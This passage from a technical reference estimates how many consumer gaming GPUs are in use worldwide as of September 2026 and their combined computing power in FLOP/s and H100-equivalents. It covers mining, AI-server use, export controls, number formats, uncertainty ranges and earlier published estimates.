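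The mining boom inflated shipments in 2021, and its end reduced them in 2022. The 2021 total includes millions of cards that gamers did not get that year. Many of those cards reached gamers second-hand in 2022, and some of the buyers would otherwise have bought new ones. Sims (2022), in *Desktop graphics card sales reach lowest point since 2005*, reports that desktop shipments in the third quarter fell 47 percent from a year earlier, and cites both the end of mining and a general slump after the pandemic lockdowns.

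Suppose that 9 million of the 49 million cards shipped in 2021 went to miners, who by the end of 2023 had sold 7 million to gamers, scrapped 1 million and kept 1 million. Ignoring ordinary retirements, gamers would have had 40 million of the 2021 cards at first and 47 million by the end of 2023. Subtracting all 9 million from a count made today would leave out 7 million cards that gamers now own.

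Subtracting the scrapped million separately would also be a mistake, because the survival function already accounts for cards that have gone out of use. The resold cards stay in the 2021 group, since resale doesn't change a card's age.

### Gaming cards in AI servers

Gaming cards appeal to AI firms because of their price. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as datacenter GPUs and offered three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. It cited news reports of Chinese workshops that add memory to gaming cards or rebuild them to fit in servers, and of resellers who stockpile them. IAPS concluded that Chinese users were probably running small or medium-sized AI jobs on such cards.

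This also happens outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Evidence Shows AI-Driven Companies Are Buying up Gaming GPUs* (2023) describes a delivery of about 60 AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX cards to the American entrepreneur George Hotz. Reports like these show that firms use gaming cards, but they are poor evidence of how many they use.

Nvidia's driver license prohibits using many gaming cards in datacenters, and the cards' size and cooling make them awkward to pack together. IAPS considered these problems manageable with enough engineering. It expected datacenter GPUs to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035.

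US export rules also limit the supply. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* explains that the rules set a performance limit of 4,800, based on a chip's speed and the number format it uses. The RTX 4090 exceeds it, but the RTX 4090D, a slower version for China, falls below it. When IAPS wrote its report, gaming cards above the limit could qualify for an exception because their makers had not designed or marketed them for datacenters.

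IAPS simulated three ways in which Chinese buyers might build a stockpile by 2035.

| Scenario | Assumptions | IAPS's view |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on gaming cards changes little |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, since the US would probably respond; an upper limit |
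| Improved enforcement | Reduced legal access, with smuggling to make up part of the difference | Shows the effect of tighter controls |

IAPS forecasts hundreds of thousands to millions of cards, and better policy and enforcement could cut both figures by a factor of about three. This forecast can't serve as a count of cards already in servers.

Chinese buyers also have alternatives to gaming cards. IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. At IAPS's ratio of three high-end gaming cards to one H100, matching the median would take roughly 2 million cards.

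### Few cards, more capacity

AI firms want the fastest cards with the most memory, so the cards they take hold more computing power than their number suggests. If a fraction *s* of all cards are in servers, and each has *r* times the capacity of an average card elsewhere, their share of total capacity is

share of capacity = sr / (1 − s + sr)

In the earlier example with a six-year mean lifetime, 240 million cards averaged 12 trillion FLOP/s each. Suppose 1 million of those cards were in servers and had 80 trillion FLOP/s each, roughly the peak of an RTX 4090. These 1 million cards would be 0.4 percent of the cards but almost 3 percent of the capacity.

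The effect was probably weaker for mining. Peddie notes that mining depends on memory speed and barely uses most of a GPU's arithmetic units, so miners could profitably keep older cards that had fast memory. In McDonald's data from November 2021, the Radeon RX 580, a 2017 model, made up a third of the AMD cards running one popular mining program. Because mining depends on memory speed, a card's hash rate is also a poor guide to its FLOP/s.

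### Which cards to count

Every working gaming card should be included in a count of existing hardware, whoever owns it, but only those in homes on the date of the estimate should be included in a count of home hardware.

| Item | Hardware that exists | Hardware in homes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC that also mines | Include | Include |
| Mining machine with several gaming cards, in a house | Include | Include, but not as a gaming PC |
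| Gaming card in a mining farm or AI server | Include | Leave out |
| Former mining card that a gamer now uses | Include once, under its original year | Include once, under its original year |
| Mining-only card or specialized machine | Leave out | Leave out |

JPR does not count mining-only cards, according to Tom's Hardware, so they don't need to be subtracted from its totals. Cibean points out in *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards* that Bitpro's $15 billion figure excludes gamers who also mined, so an estimate based on it needs no further correction for them.

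A count of gaming cards in homes needs to exclude only the cards still working elsewhere, which are far fewer than miners bought. Neumueller's combined hash rate for March 2023 was 197 TH/s, equivalent to 2 to 5 million cards at the rates used above. Some of those cards were in people's homes, and specialized machines did part of the mining.

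## Turning a count of cards into computing power

The last factor in the formula is the capacity of one card. Manufacturers rate each model in several ways, and the ratings differ widely. Nvidia gives the GeForce RTX 5090 a peak of 104.8 trillion operations per second for ordinary arithmetic but advertises it at 3,352 trillion. An estimate therefore has to use the same kind of rating for every card.

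### From cores and clock speed to FLOP/s

A chip's peak speed is the product of three numbers:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × clock speed × operations per unit per cycle

Nvidia calls the ordinary arithmetic units in its GPUs CUDA cores. In each clock cycle, a core can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). By convention, this counts as two operations.

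The RTX 5070 was the most common card in Steam's November survey. Nvidia's *RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025) lists it with 6,144 cores and a boost clock, or rated top speed, of 2.512 billion cycles per second. Its peak is therefore

6,144 × 2.512 billion × 2 = 30.9 trillion FLOP/s,

which is also Nvidia's own figure. The formula is useful for catching misprints. The same document gives the older RTX 3080 a peak of 34.1 trillion, but 8,704 cores at 1.71 billion cycles per second can do only 29.8 trillion. The larger number belongs to the RTX 3080 Ti, according to Nvidia's *Ada GPU Architecture* (2022).

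Games rarely reach this peak, partly because they also need whole-number arithmetic, for example to work out where data sits in memory. In the RTX 50 series, a core can do whole-number or floating-point arithmetic in a given cycle, but not both, so every whole-number operation takes the place of a floating-point one.

### Number formats and tensor cores

The 30.9 trillion figure is for 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. A 16-bit number holds about three, and an 8-bit number barely more than one. AI models still work well with less precision, and shorter numbers use less memory and need smaller circuits.

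Most of the work in an AI model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Tensor cores are separate units that do only this. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each first-generation tensor core, from 2017, multiplied two four-by-four matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third matrix, using 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. Later versions handle larger matrices and more formats.

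The RTX 5070 has 192 tensor cores. Its 8-bit rating works out to 512 operations per core per cycle:

192 × 2.512 billion × 512 = 247 trillion operations per second

That is eight times its 32-bit peak. With 16-bit numbers the tensor cores run half as fast, at 123.5 trillion.

Many older cards can't do this. Nvidia's GTX 10 series, from 2016, and GTX 16 series, from 2019, have no tensor cores, and the latter includes the still common GTX 1650. Nvidia added them to gaming cards with the RTX 20 series in 2018. The RTX 20 and 30 series can process 8-bit integers but not 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Nvidia's gaming cards could process starting with the RTX 40 series in 2022. AMD's gaming cards gained 8-bit floating point only with the RX 9000 series in 2025.

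### Dense and sparse ratings

From the RTX 30 series onward, Nvidia also publishes a "sparse" rating that is twice the ordinary, or dense, one. It applies only when at least two of every four neighboring values in a matrix are zero, which the chip can then skip. Developers have to prepare a model specially to meet this condition, and most models don't meet it, so dense ratings are the better basis for an estimate.

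Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists 3,352 trillion operations per second, which is a sparse rating for 4-bit numbers. The card's dense 8-bit rating is 838 trillion, a quarter as much. Using the advertised number for new cards and 8-bit ratings for old ones would also exaggerate progress. The RTX 5090's 3,352 trillion is 5.9 times the RTX 3090's sparse 8-bit rating of 569 trillion, but the improvement in dense 8-bit operations is 2.9-fold, the same as for 32-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues say that "Huang's law," a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress, also mixes formats, and that this nearly doubles the rate they find for datacenter GPUs.

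### Half speed for precise sums

Multiplying large matrices means adding up thousands of products, and the running total can lose accuracy if the chip stores it in too few bits. In 16-bit floating point, for example, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049. Developers who train AI models therefore usually keep the totals in 32 bits, even when the numbers being multiplied have only 16 or 8.

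GeForce tensor cores run at half speed when they multiply floating-point numbers and keep the running totals in 32-bit precision. The RTX 4090 peaks at 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 16-bit totals, but at 165 trillion with 32-bit totals. The H100 doesn't slow down with 32-bit totals. IAPS reports that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. The half rate is probably an example, since Nvidia's RTX A6000 workstation card uses the same chip design as the RTX 3090 and runs at full speed.

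Nvidia's documents give different ratings for the RTX 4090's 8-bit floating-point speed. The 2022 document lists 660.6 trillion operations per second with either 16-bit or 32-bit totals. The 2025 document lists 330.3 trillion with 32-bit totals, half the earlier figure. Both list 660.6 trillion for 8-bit integers.

### The H100-equivalent

Totals in trillions of operations are hard to picture, so analysts often convert them into a number of well-known chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the H100-equivalent (H100e) as a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second, integer or floating-point, divided by those of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit numbers because major AI companies now use them widely to train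 and run models.

The table applies this definition to eight gaming cards. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| Card | Year | 32-bit | 16-bit dense | 8-bit dense | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1060 | 2016 | 4.4 | – | – | about 0 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 14.2 | 114 | 228 | 0.115 |
| RTX 3070 | 2020 | 20.3 | 81 | 163 | 0.082 |
| RTX 3060 | 2021 | 12.7 | 51 | 102 | 0.051 |
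| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 82.6 | 330 | 661 | 0.334 |
| RTX 4060 | 2023 | 15.1 | 60 | 121 | 0.061 |
| RTX 5070 | 2025 | 30.9 | 123 | 247 | 0.125 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 104.8 | 419 | 838 | 0.423 |
| *H100, for comparison* | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 |

The figures for the GTX 1060, RTX 3060 and RTX 4060 come from the formula, using Nvidia's core counts and boost clocks. The other gaming cards' figures come from the two architecture documents. The 16-bit column assumes the gaming cards use 16-bit totals; with 32-bit totals, their speeds would be half as high. The GTX 1060's ordinary cores can process 8-bit integers at about four times their 32-bit speed, but that is worth less than 0.01 H100e, and the calculations below leave it out.

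A newer card may be slower in some formats. The RTX 3070 is 43 percent faster than the RTX 2080 Ti at 32-bit arithmetic but 29 percent slower at dense 8-bit operations. For the newer card, Nvidia doubled the number of 32-bit cores in each block of the chip but did not raise the block's dense 8-bit speed.

Baker and colleagues equate 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s. This is correct for the RTX 4090 on peak dense 8-bit operations, since 100 × 660.6 ÷ 1,979 = 33.4. But the same 100 cards equal 17 H100s in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with totals kept in 32 bits, and 123 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The ratio also varies by card. On peak dense 8-bit operations, 100 RTX 5090s would equal 42 H100s.

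The format could also matter legally. The draft treaty mentioned at the start sets its limit at 16 H100s and counts each as 989 trillion FLOP/s, the H100's dense 16-bit rating. Forty-eight RTX 4090s would exceed that limit if inspectors used the card's rating with 16-bit totals, but it would take 96 if they used the rating with 32-bit totals.

### The average card

Most gaming PCs have a GPU much slower than an RTX 4090, so an average has to weight each model by its share of the Steam survey. *8月Steam硬件调查* (吕, 2026) lists the ten most common discrete models in August, eight of them sold mainly as desktop cards. Its shares are slightly higher than those in the earlier table, apparently because they cover only Windows PCs.

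| Desktop card | Share of PCs | 32-bit | 8-bit dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 3.92% | 12.7 | 102 |
| RTX 5070 | 3.77% | 30.9 | 247 |
| RTX 4060 | 3.60% | 15.1 | 121 |
| RTX 3050 | 3.21% | 9.1 | 73 |
| RTX 5060 | 3.16% | 19.2 | 153 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 2.55% | 23.7 | 190 |
| GTX 1650 | 2.49% | 3.0 | – |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 2.37% | 22.1 | 176 |

The cards' average speed, weighted by share, is 17 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits and 135 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Each average is the sum of every card's speed times its share, divided by the combined share of 25.07 percent.

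These eight models make up just over a third of the desktop cards in the survey. The rest range from the GTX 1050 Ti, at about 2 trillion FLOP/s, to the RTX 5090, at 105 trillion. Leaving them out would make the average too low, because high-end models are individually rare but very fast.

The August sample gives some indication of how many of the remaining cards are fast. The RTX 50 series had 17.88 percent of the sample, and the models in 吕's top ten account for 12.14 points of that. The other 5.74 points include the RTX 5070 Ti, 5080 and 5090. AMD's RX 9000 series adds 2.48 points. The two groups make up about a fifth of the remaining desktop cards, though some of them are cheaper models or laptop chips. Earlier high-end cards also count as fast, such as the RTX 4080 Super, which *NVIDIA Ada Lovelace Architecture GPUs List* puts at 52.2 trillion FLOP/s. The calculation below assumes that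 a quarter of the remaining desktop cards are high-end, 35 percent are mid-range and 40 percent are old or cheap.

Laptop chips need their own row because they often share a name with a much faster desktop card. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* gives the RTX 5090 Laptop 10,496 cores, less than half as many as the desktop RTX 5090. The laptop chip's speed ranges from 44 trillion FLOP/s at 95 watts to 57 trillion at 150 watts, depending on how much power the laptop's maker allows. Counting it as a desktop RTX 5090 would overstate its computing power by roughly a factor of two. The most common laptop model, the RTX 4060 Laptop, has as many cores as the desktop RTX 4060 but usually runs them more slowly, for a total of 9 to 15 trillion FLOP/s. An average of 12 trillion FLOP/s for all laptop GPUs seems reasonable.

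Models too rare for Valve to list are harder to judge. Many are probably old, but some are expensive cards that few people bought. The table assumes that these cards deliver 8 trillion FLOP/s each and that fewer than half have tensor cores.

| Group | Share of discrete GPUs | 32-bit | 8-bit dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight most common desktop models | 27% | 17 | 135 |
| Other desktop cards, high-end | 12% | 50 | 400 |
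| Other desktop cards, mid-range | 16% | 25 | 200 |
| Other desktop cards, old or cheap | 19% | 6 | 20 |
| Models labeled as laptop GPUs | 17% | 12 | 96 |
| Unlisted models | 9% | 8 | 30 |
| **Average** | | **18.5** | **139** |

The average gaming GPU therefore has a peak of about 18.5 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits and 139 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 0.07 H100e, so about 14 of them equal one H100.

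The desktop cards alone average 21 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, well above the 12 trillion in the earlier example about lifetimes. That example used an assumed average of 20 trillion for new cards, and an RTX 5070 is 50% faster than that.

The share of high-end cards is the largest source of uncertainty. These cards are 12 percent of the total in the table but hold a third of its 8-bit capacity. If their share were 8 percent, with old or cheap cards making up the difference, the average would fall from 0.070 to 0.063 H100e per card. At 16 percent, it would rise to 0.078.

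Laptops matter somewhat less, since using the shipment data's ratio of 0.75 laptop GPUs per desktop card would lower the average by about a tenth. The unlisted models hardly matter. Even if they were as fast as the listed ones on average, the result would rise only to 0.076 H100e.

AMD's older cards cause a smaller error. The mid-range and high-end rows use Nvidia's ratio of eight 8-bit operations for each 32-bit one, but AMD cards from before the RX 9000 series do far fewer 8-bit operations per 32-bit one. These cards are a small part of the fleet, so this makes the average only slightly too high. Given all these errors, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.055 to 0.085 H100e.

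### How the format changes the total

The choice of number format changes the result far more than any of these errors. The next table converts 100 million average gaming GPUs into H100s using five ratings, each compared with the H100's rating in the same format.

| Rating used | Average gaming GPU | H100 | 100 million gaming GPUs, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 18.5 | 67 | 28 million |
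| 16-bit, with 16-bit totals | 70 | 989 | 7.0 million |
| 16-bit, with 32-bit totals | 35 | 989 | 3.5 million |
| 8-bit integers | 139 | 1,979 | 7.0 million |
| 8-bit floating point, with 32-bit totals | 52 | 1,979 | 2.6 million |

The last row counts only cards that support 8-bit floating point. RTX 40 and 50 cards provide 81 percent of the 8-bit capacity of the eight common desktop models. The row is based on an assumed share of 75 percent for the whole fleet.

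The same 100 million GPUs are thus equivalent to between 2.6 million and 28 million H100s, depending on the number format. Epoch AI notes that the choice of format usually matters little when comparing AI chips, because their speed tends to double each time the numbers become half as long. Gaming cards follow this pattern between 16 and 8 bits, but the pattern doesn't extend to 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia gave the H100 far more tensor-core capacity than gaming cards, so its 8-bit rating is about 30 times its ordinary 32-bit rating, compared with eight times for recent GeForce cards.

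Each row is valid for a different purpose. The 32-bit row suits graphics and many kinds of scientific simulation. The 8-bit integer row is a fair measure for running AI models and matches Epoch AI's definition, so it suits comparisons between gaming GPUs and published datacenter totals. For training, the rows with 32-bit totals are closer to what a developer would get. An estimate of gaming GPUs' value for training should therefore be about half the standard H100e figure or less, before any other adjustments.

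The worst mistake is comparing speeds measured in different number formats. Dividing the combined 32-bit speed of 100 million gaming GPUs by the 8-bit speed of one H100 would give the equivalent of only 0.9 million H100s, an eighth of the standard result.

### What peak figures leave out

A peak rating assumes that every arithmetic unit has data to work on in every cycle. Whether it does depends largely on memory.

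A card's memory size limits which programs it can run. An AI model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 70 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits each. It fits into an H100's 80 GB but would need at least six RTX 5070s with 12 GB each. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports that 8 GB was the most common amount of graphics memory in Steam's November survey, at 35 percent of PCs, and that only 2.3 percent had 24 GB. The suspected error in that month's memory data makes the 8 GB figure doubtful. 3DMGame's *RTX 3060还在统治Steam RTX 5070杀进前五* (2026) puts the 8 GB share at 26 percent in May, which still made it the most common size.

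Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, limits speed. Suppose an RTX 5070 runs a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, for one user. The card has to read all 8 GB to produce each word or part of a word, so its bandwidth of 672 GB per second allows at most 84 of these a second. Each takes about 16 billion operations, so the card performs at most about 1.3 trillion operations per second, or half a percent of its 8-bit peak. Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because it can apply each number it reads to every user's request.

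Datacenter GPUs use faster, more expensive memory, and IAPS names lower bandwidth as one of the main reasons a gaming card would process AI work more slowly. A gaming card does have less bandwidth than a datacenter GPU, but not relative to its computing power. The RTX 5070 has an eighth of the H100's 8-bit speed and a fifth of its bandwidth. Eight RTX 5070s together would match an H100's 8-bit speed and exceed its memory size and bandwidth.

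Eight cards working together have to exchange data, and gaming cards do this more slowly than H100s. H100s in the same server can send each other about 450 GB per second in each direction. An RTX 5070 communicates through the PC's expansion slot at up to about 64 GB per second, and RTX 30 and 40 cards get half that. Links between homes are thousands of times slower. Sending the 14 GB of a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format takes 0.03 seconds between two H100s, but about 19 minutes over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second. Training a large model requires chips to exchange results repeatedly, so gaming PCs in separate homes would spend most of their time waiting for data unless the training method exchanged it very rarely. Link speed matters much less for work that divides into independent jobs, such as running a small model separately on each PC.

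Even well-connected datacenter chips fall far short of their peak speed. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 percent of the H100's peak 16-bit speed when training Llama 3.1. An H100e figure compares peak speeds, so it doesn't account for this shortfall in either gaming cards or H100s. If both achieved 40 percent of their peak, the ratio between them would stay the same. If gaming cards achieved only 10 percent on some job while H100s achieved 40 percent, 100 million gaming GPUs would do the work of fewer than 2 million H100s instead of 7 million.

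## A full estimate, and how it compares with published ones

The estimate below combines the values for every factor in the formula to give a figure for the end of September 2026. It is this reference's own calculation, not a published figure, and several of its inputs are judgments that better data could overturn.

### The inputs

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards shipped since 2016 (millions) | 438 | 461 | 484 |
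| Laptop GPUs shipped per desktop card | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Mean lifetime, desktop cards (years) | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean lifetime, laptop GPUs (years) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Consumer GPUs outside mining farms and servers, as a share of all those in use | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| Average 32-bit capacity (trillion FLOP/s) | 12 | 15 | 18.5 |
| Average capacity in H100e | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.070 |

The desktop range allows 5 percent either way for restated figures and the weak years in the series. Lifetimes follow a Weibull curve with k = 2, which matched the decline of old cards on Steam better than a bell curve did. Laptop GPUs have a lifetime one year shorter in the estimate, since they depend on the rest of the machine.

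The 89 percent is the least certain input. It comes from assuming that one GPU in ten is a workstation model and one in a hundred is in a mining farm or an AI server.

The central estimate of capacity per GPU is below the Steam average of 18.5 trillion FLOP/s and 0.070 H100e because the shipment count includes many more laptops than the Steam sample, as well as office and family PCs whose owners had little reason to buy a fast card.

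### The result

Each row below multiplies a year's shipments by the fraction still in use. Laptop shipments are 0.75 times desktop shipments in every year.

| Year sold | Desktop cards shipped (millions) | Desktop fraction in use | Desktop cards in use (millions) | Laptop fraction in use | Laptop GPUs in use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, to September | 35.5 | 100% | 35 | 100% | 27 |
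| 2025 | 44.8 | 97% | 43 | 95% | 32 |
| 2024 | 34.7 | 90% | 31 | 85% | 22 |
| 2023 | 30 | 79% | 24 | 72% | 16 |
| 2022 | 37.9 | 67% | 26 | 57% | 16 |
| 2021 | 49.5 | 55% | 27 | 42% | 16 |
| 2020 | 42 | 43% | 18 | 29% | 9 |
| 2019 | 39 | 32% | 12 | 19% | 6 |
| 2018 | 48 | 23% | 11 | 12% | 4 |
| 2017 | 52 | 15% | 8 | 7% | 3 |
| 2016 | 48 | 10% | 5 | 4% | 1 |
| **Total** | **461** | | **240** | | **152** |

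The two totals add up to 392 million, and 89 percent of that is about 350 million gaming GPUs. At 15 trillion FLOP/s each, their combined 32-bit capacity is 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At 0.055 H100e each, they are equivalent to about 19 million H100s.

The sum starts in 2016, so it leaves out cards sold before then. If makers sold desktop cards at the 2016 rate in earlier years, about 7 million of those older cards would still be in use, or 35 million if the mean lifetime is eight years. They would add almost nothing to the total capacity.

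### The same count from Steam

The Steam survey implies up to 173 million discrete GPUs, assuming each of 200 million users has one computer. At the Steam averages, those GPUs total 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 12 million H100e.

The 32-bit average was based on eight common models and an assumed mix for the rest, but a longer list supports it. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU* (2026) gives the July shares of the 30 most common discrete GPUs, which together were in 59 percent of the surveyed computers. Weighting the manufacturers' rated speeds by those shares, and counting every laptop chip as 12 trillion FLOP/s, gives an average of 19 trillion FLOP/s.

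The shipment-based estimate therefore has twice as many GPUs as the Steam-based one, but only 1.6 times the capacity. The central capacity input implies that the 176 million GPUs missing from the Steam count average 0.040 H100e each, a little over half the figure for GPUs in the Steam count.

Splitting both counts into laptop GPUs and desktop cards helps show where they differ. The Steam split uses the ratio found among the newer models in Steam's count, 0.37 laptop GPUs per desktop card.

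| | From shipments (millions) | From Steam (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards | 214 | 126 | 1.7 |
| Laptop GPUs | 135 | 47 | 2.9 |

Many desktop cards are in PCs that nobody uses for games. Jon Peddie Research's *The Balance of Power in Gaming Report 2018* (2018) estimated that 73.8 percent of add-in boards end up in gaming PCs. It put the consumer share at 95 percent for high-end hardware and 60 percent for the cheapest tier. If 73.8 percent of the 240 million desktop cards are in gaming PCs, that would be 177 million, compared with 126 million on Steam.

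Second PCs and other game stores could account for most of the remaining 51 million. If a quarter of Steam users had a second gaming desktop, the Steam count would rise to about 158 million. Adding 10 percent for people who never use Steam would bring the total to 173 million. Both fractions are guesses, but not extreme ones, since more than half of Steam's users played on more than one device in 2025.

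The laptop gap is harder to explain. Jon Peddie Research said in the same report that not many notebooks are used for gaming, even those with discrete GPUs. That could account for a large part of the gap. The rest may come from an error in the shipment data. If makers had shipped only 0.37 laptop GPUs per desktop card, the shipment method would give 280 million GPUs instead of 350 million.

The two methods also measure slightly different things. Jon Peddie Research's *Surprise Steam says more gamers use Nvidia than AMD* notes that Steam's data mainly represent consumer gamers. The true count of consumer GPUs should therefore be higher than Steam's, by an amount that depends mostly on the laptops.

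### Combining the uncertainties

The simplest way to get a range is to calculate once with every low input and once with every high one, which gives 180 million to 575 million GPUs. This range is safe but too wide, because the total would reach either end only if every input were wrong in the same direction and by its full amount.

Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a more realistic range. A computer picks a random value from each input's range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90 percent of the totals is the range to report.

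When the inputs are independent and roughly multiply together, a shortcut gives a result close to the simulation's. The shortcut is to change one input at a time, take the natural logarithm of each change's effect on the total, square the logarithms, add them, and take the square root of the sum.

Taken one at a time, the low-end assumptions for lifetimes, the consumer share, the laptop ratio and desktop shipments reduce the count by 35, 10, 8 and 5 percent, respectively. This multiplies the count by 0.65, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, and the logarithms of those factors are −0.43, −0.11, −0.08 and −0.05. Their squares add up to about 0.21, and the square root of that is 0.46. The low end is therefore e^(−0.46), or 63 percent, of the central count, which is about 220 million.

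The next table uses this shortcut and treats each input's low and high values as a 90 percent range.

| | GPUs in use | 32-bit FLOP/s | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 350 million | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 19 million |
| All inputs low, all inputs high | 180–575 million | 2.7–9.0 × 10²¹ | 10–34 million |
| Sampling shortcut | 220–470 million | 3.7–6.9 × 10²¹ | 14–26 million |

A longer lifetime adds older GPUs to the count, and the capacity columns also account for their lower speed. These columns are calculated on the assumption that each year's GPUs are 25 percent faster than the last and that laptop chips are 60 percent as fast as desktop ones. Multiplying the lowest count by the lowest average, and the highest count by the highest average, would instead give 8 to 40 million H100e.

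The same one-at-a-time changes show which inputs matter most.

| Input changed to its low or high value | Effect on GPUs in use | Effect on H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Average capacity | none | −18% to +27% |
| Mean lifetimes | −35% to +30% | −20% to +13% |
| Laptop GPUs per desktop card | −8% to +13% | −6% to +10% |
| Consumer share outside farms and servers | −10% to +7% | −10% to +7% |
| Desktop shipments | −5% to +5% | −5% to +5% |

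Desktop shipments are the best-documented input but the least important, so a better quarterly count from Jon Peddie Research would hardly narrow the estimate. A survey of what people do with their old cards would greatly narrow the range for the number of cards in use. The capacity estimate would improve most from knowing how many of those cards are high-end.

Sampling assumes that the inputs are independent and their ranges wide enough, and more draws can't correct the result if either assumption is wrong. The Steam count of 173 million GPUs and 12 million H100e is below the low end of both sampled ranges, which is a reason to favor their lower halves. A cautious user could take 12 to 26 million H100e as the range, or 19 million if they need a single figure.

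### Earlier totals

Few estimates of this kind have been published, and most are out of date. Hilbert and López inventoried the world's computing up to 2007, and AI Impacts used that inventory in 2016 to check its own estimate. Jon Peddie Research counted gaming GPUs in its 2018 report, and AI Impacts published a total for all GPUs in 2023.

| Estimate | Date it describes | What it covers | Total |
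|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | General-purpose computers and specialized chips | 1.96 × 10²⁰ instructions per second |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | End of 2015 | All computing hardware | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| Jon Peddie Research, 2018 | 2017 | PC GPUs used for games, integrated ones included | 489 million GPUs |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Early 2023 | All GPUs, in PCs and datacenters | 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (1.40 to 7.71) |
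| This reference | September 2026 | Consumer discrete GPUs in PCs | 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (3.7 to 6.9) |

Hilbert and López covered 60 categories of technology from 1986 to 2007. They measured computing power in instructions per second, which are only roughly comparable to FLOP/s. Specialized chips, including GPUs, made up about 97 percent of their 2007 total, and the capacity of these chips had grown by 86 percent a year.

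The researcher Vipul Naik extended that growth to February 2014 and got 10²² to 10²⁴ operations per second. Grace (2016) tested this projection by estimating the value of that much hardware. With two more years of growth, and at the price then of about $3 per billion FLOP/s, the hardware would have been worth between 40 and 4,000 percent of all the world's wealth. Grace concluded that the hardware total was wrong, since people weren't spending nearly enough to buy that much.

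AI Impacts then estimated the world's computing power from hardware spending. It estimated that the world spent $300 billion to $1,500 billion on computing hardware in 2015, which would buy 1 to 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at $3 per billion FLOP/s. Assuming that hardware lasts three years, it multiplied by three to get a total stock of 3 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. It thought the true figure was probably lower, by up to a factor of four, but set the bottom of the range at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s because the stock had presumably not shrunk since 2007.

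That method assumes every dollar bought the cheapest GPU, although much of the money must have gone on processors, storage and other equipment with far fewer FLOP/s per dollar. It also implied that the world's computing capacity had grown by at most 25 percent a year since 2007, a slowdown that AI Impacts found surprising and couldn't explain.

Jon Peddie Research describes its 2018 count of 489 million gaming GPUs as an installed base, but it never subtracts GPUs that wear out. The total rises by 50.23 million, from 438.76 million in 2016 to 488.99 million in 2017, which is exactly the number of gaming GPUs the report gives for 2017 alone. In every earlier year in the table, the total also rises by exactly that year's number.

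The report also describes its equipment count as covering boards acquired over the past three years. Adding only the figures for 2015 to 2017 gives 140 million GPUs. At the report's average of about 46 million a year, a six-year mean lifetime would give roughly 275 million. The breakdown by maker is also inconsistent, since Nvidia's cumulative row grows by 263 million over six years, while its yearly figures for the same period add up to 127 million.

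AMD commissioned the report, whose main finding is that 53 percent of gamers play on AMD's Radeon graphics. That result depends on including consoles, most of which used AMD chips. With consoles, the report's total is over 800 million machines, although its tables for 2017 add up to about 690 million.

The 2023 estimate is the closest in method to the one above, and both assume a mean lifetime of six years. AI Impacts took the yearly size of the GPU market from consulting firms and multiplied it by a trend in 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. It assumed that the market grew slowly before 2017 and quickly afterward. The central case used the price-performance trend for GPUs of all kinds, the low case used the trend for machine-learning GPUs, and the high case used the trend for the best-value GPUs on the market.

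Applying one trend to the whole market is a weakness, because gaming cards offer several times more performance per dollar than datacenter chips. The market figures are also a weakness, because the consulting firms' full reports are behind paywalls and at least one seems to include the integrated GPUs in Apple devices. AI Impacts added a note in December 2024 that its figures probably describe peak rather than typical performance. The figures here also describe peak performance.

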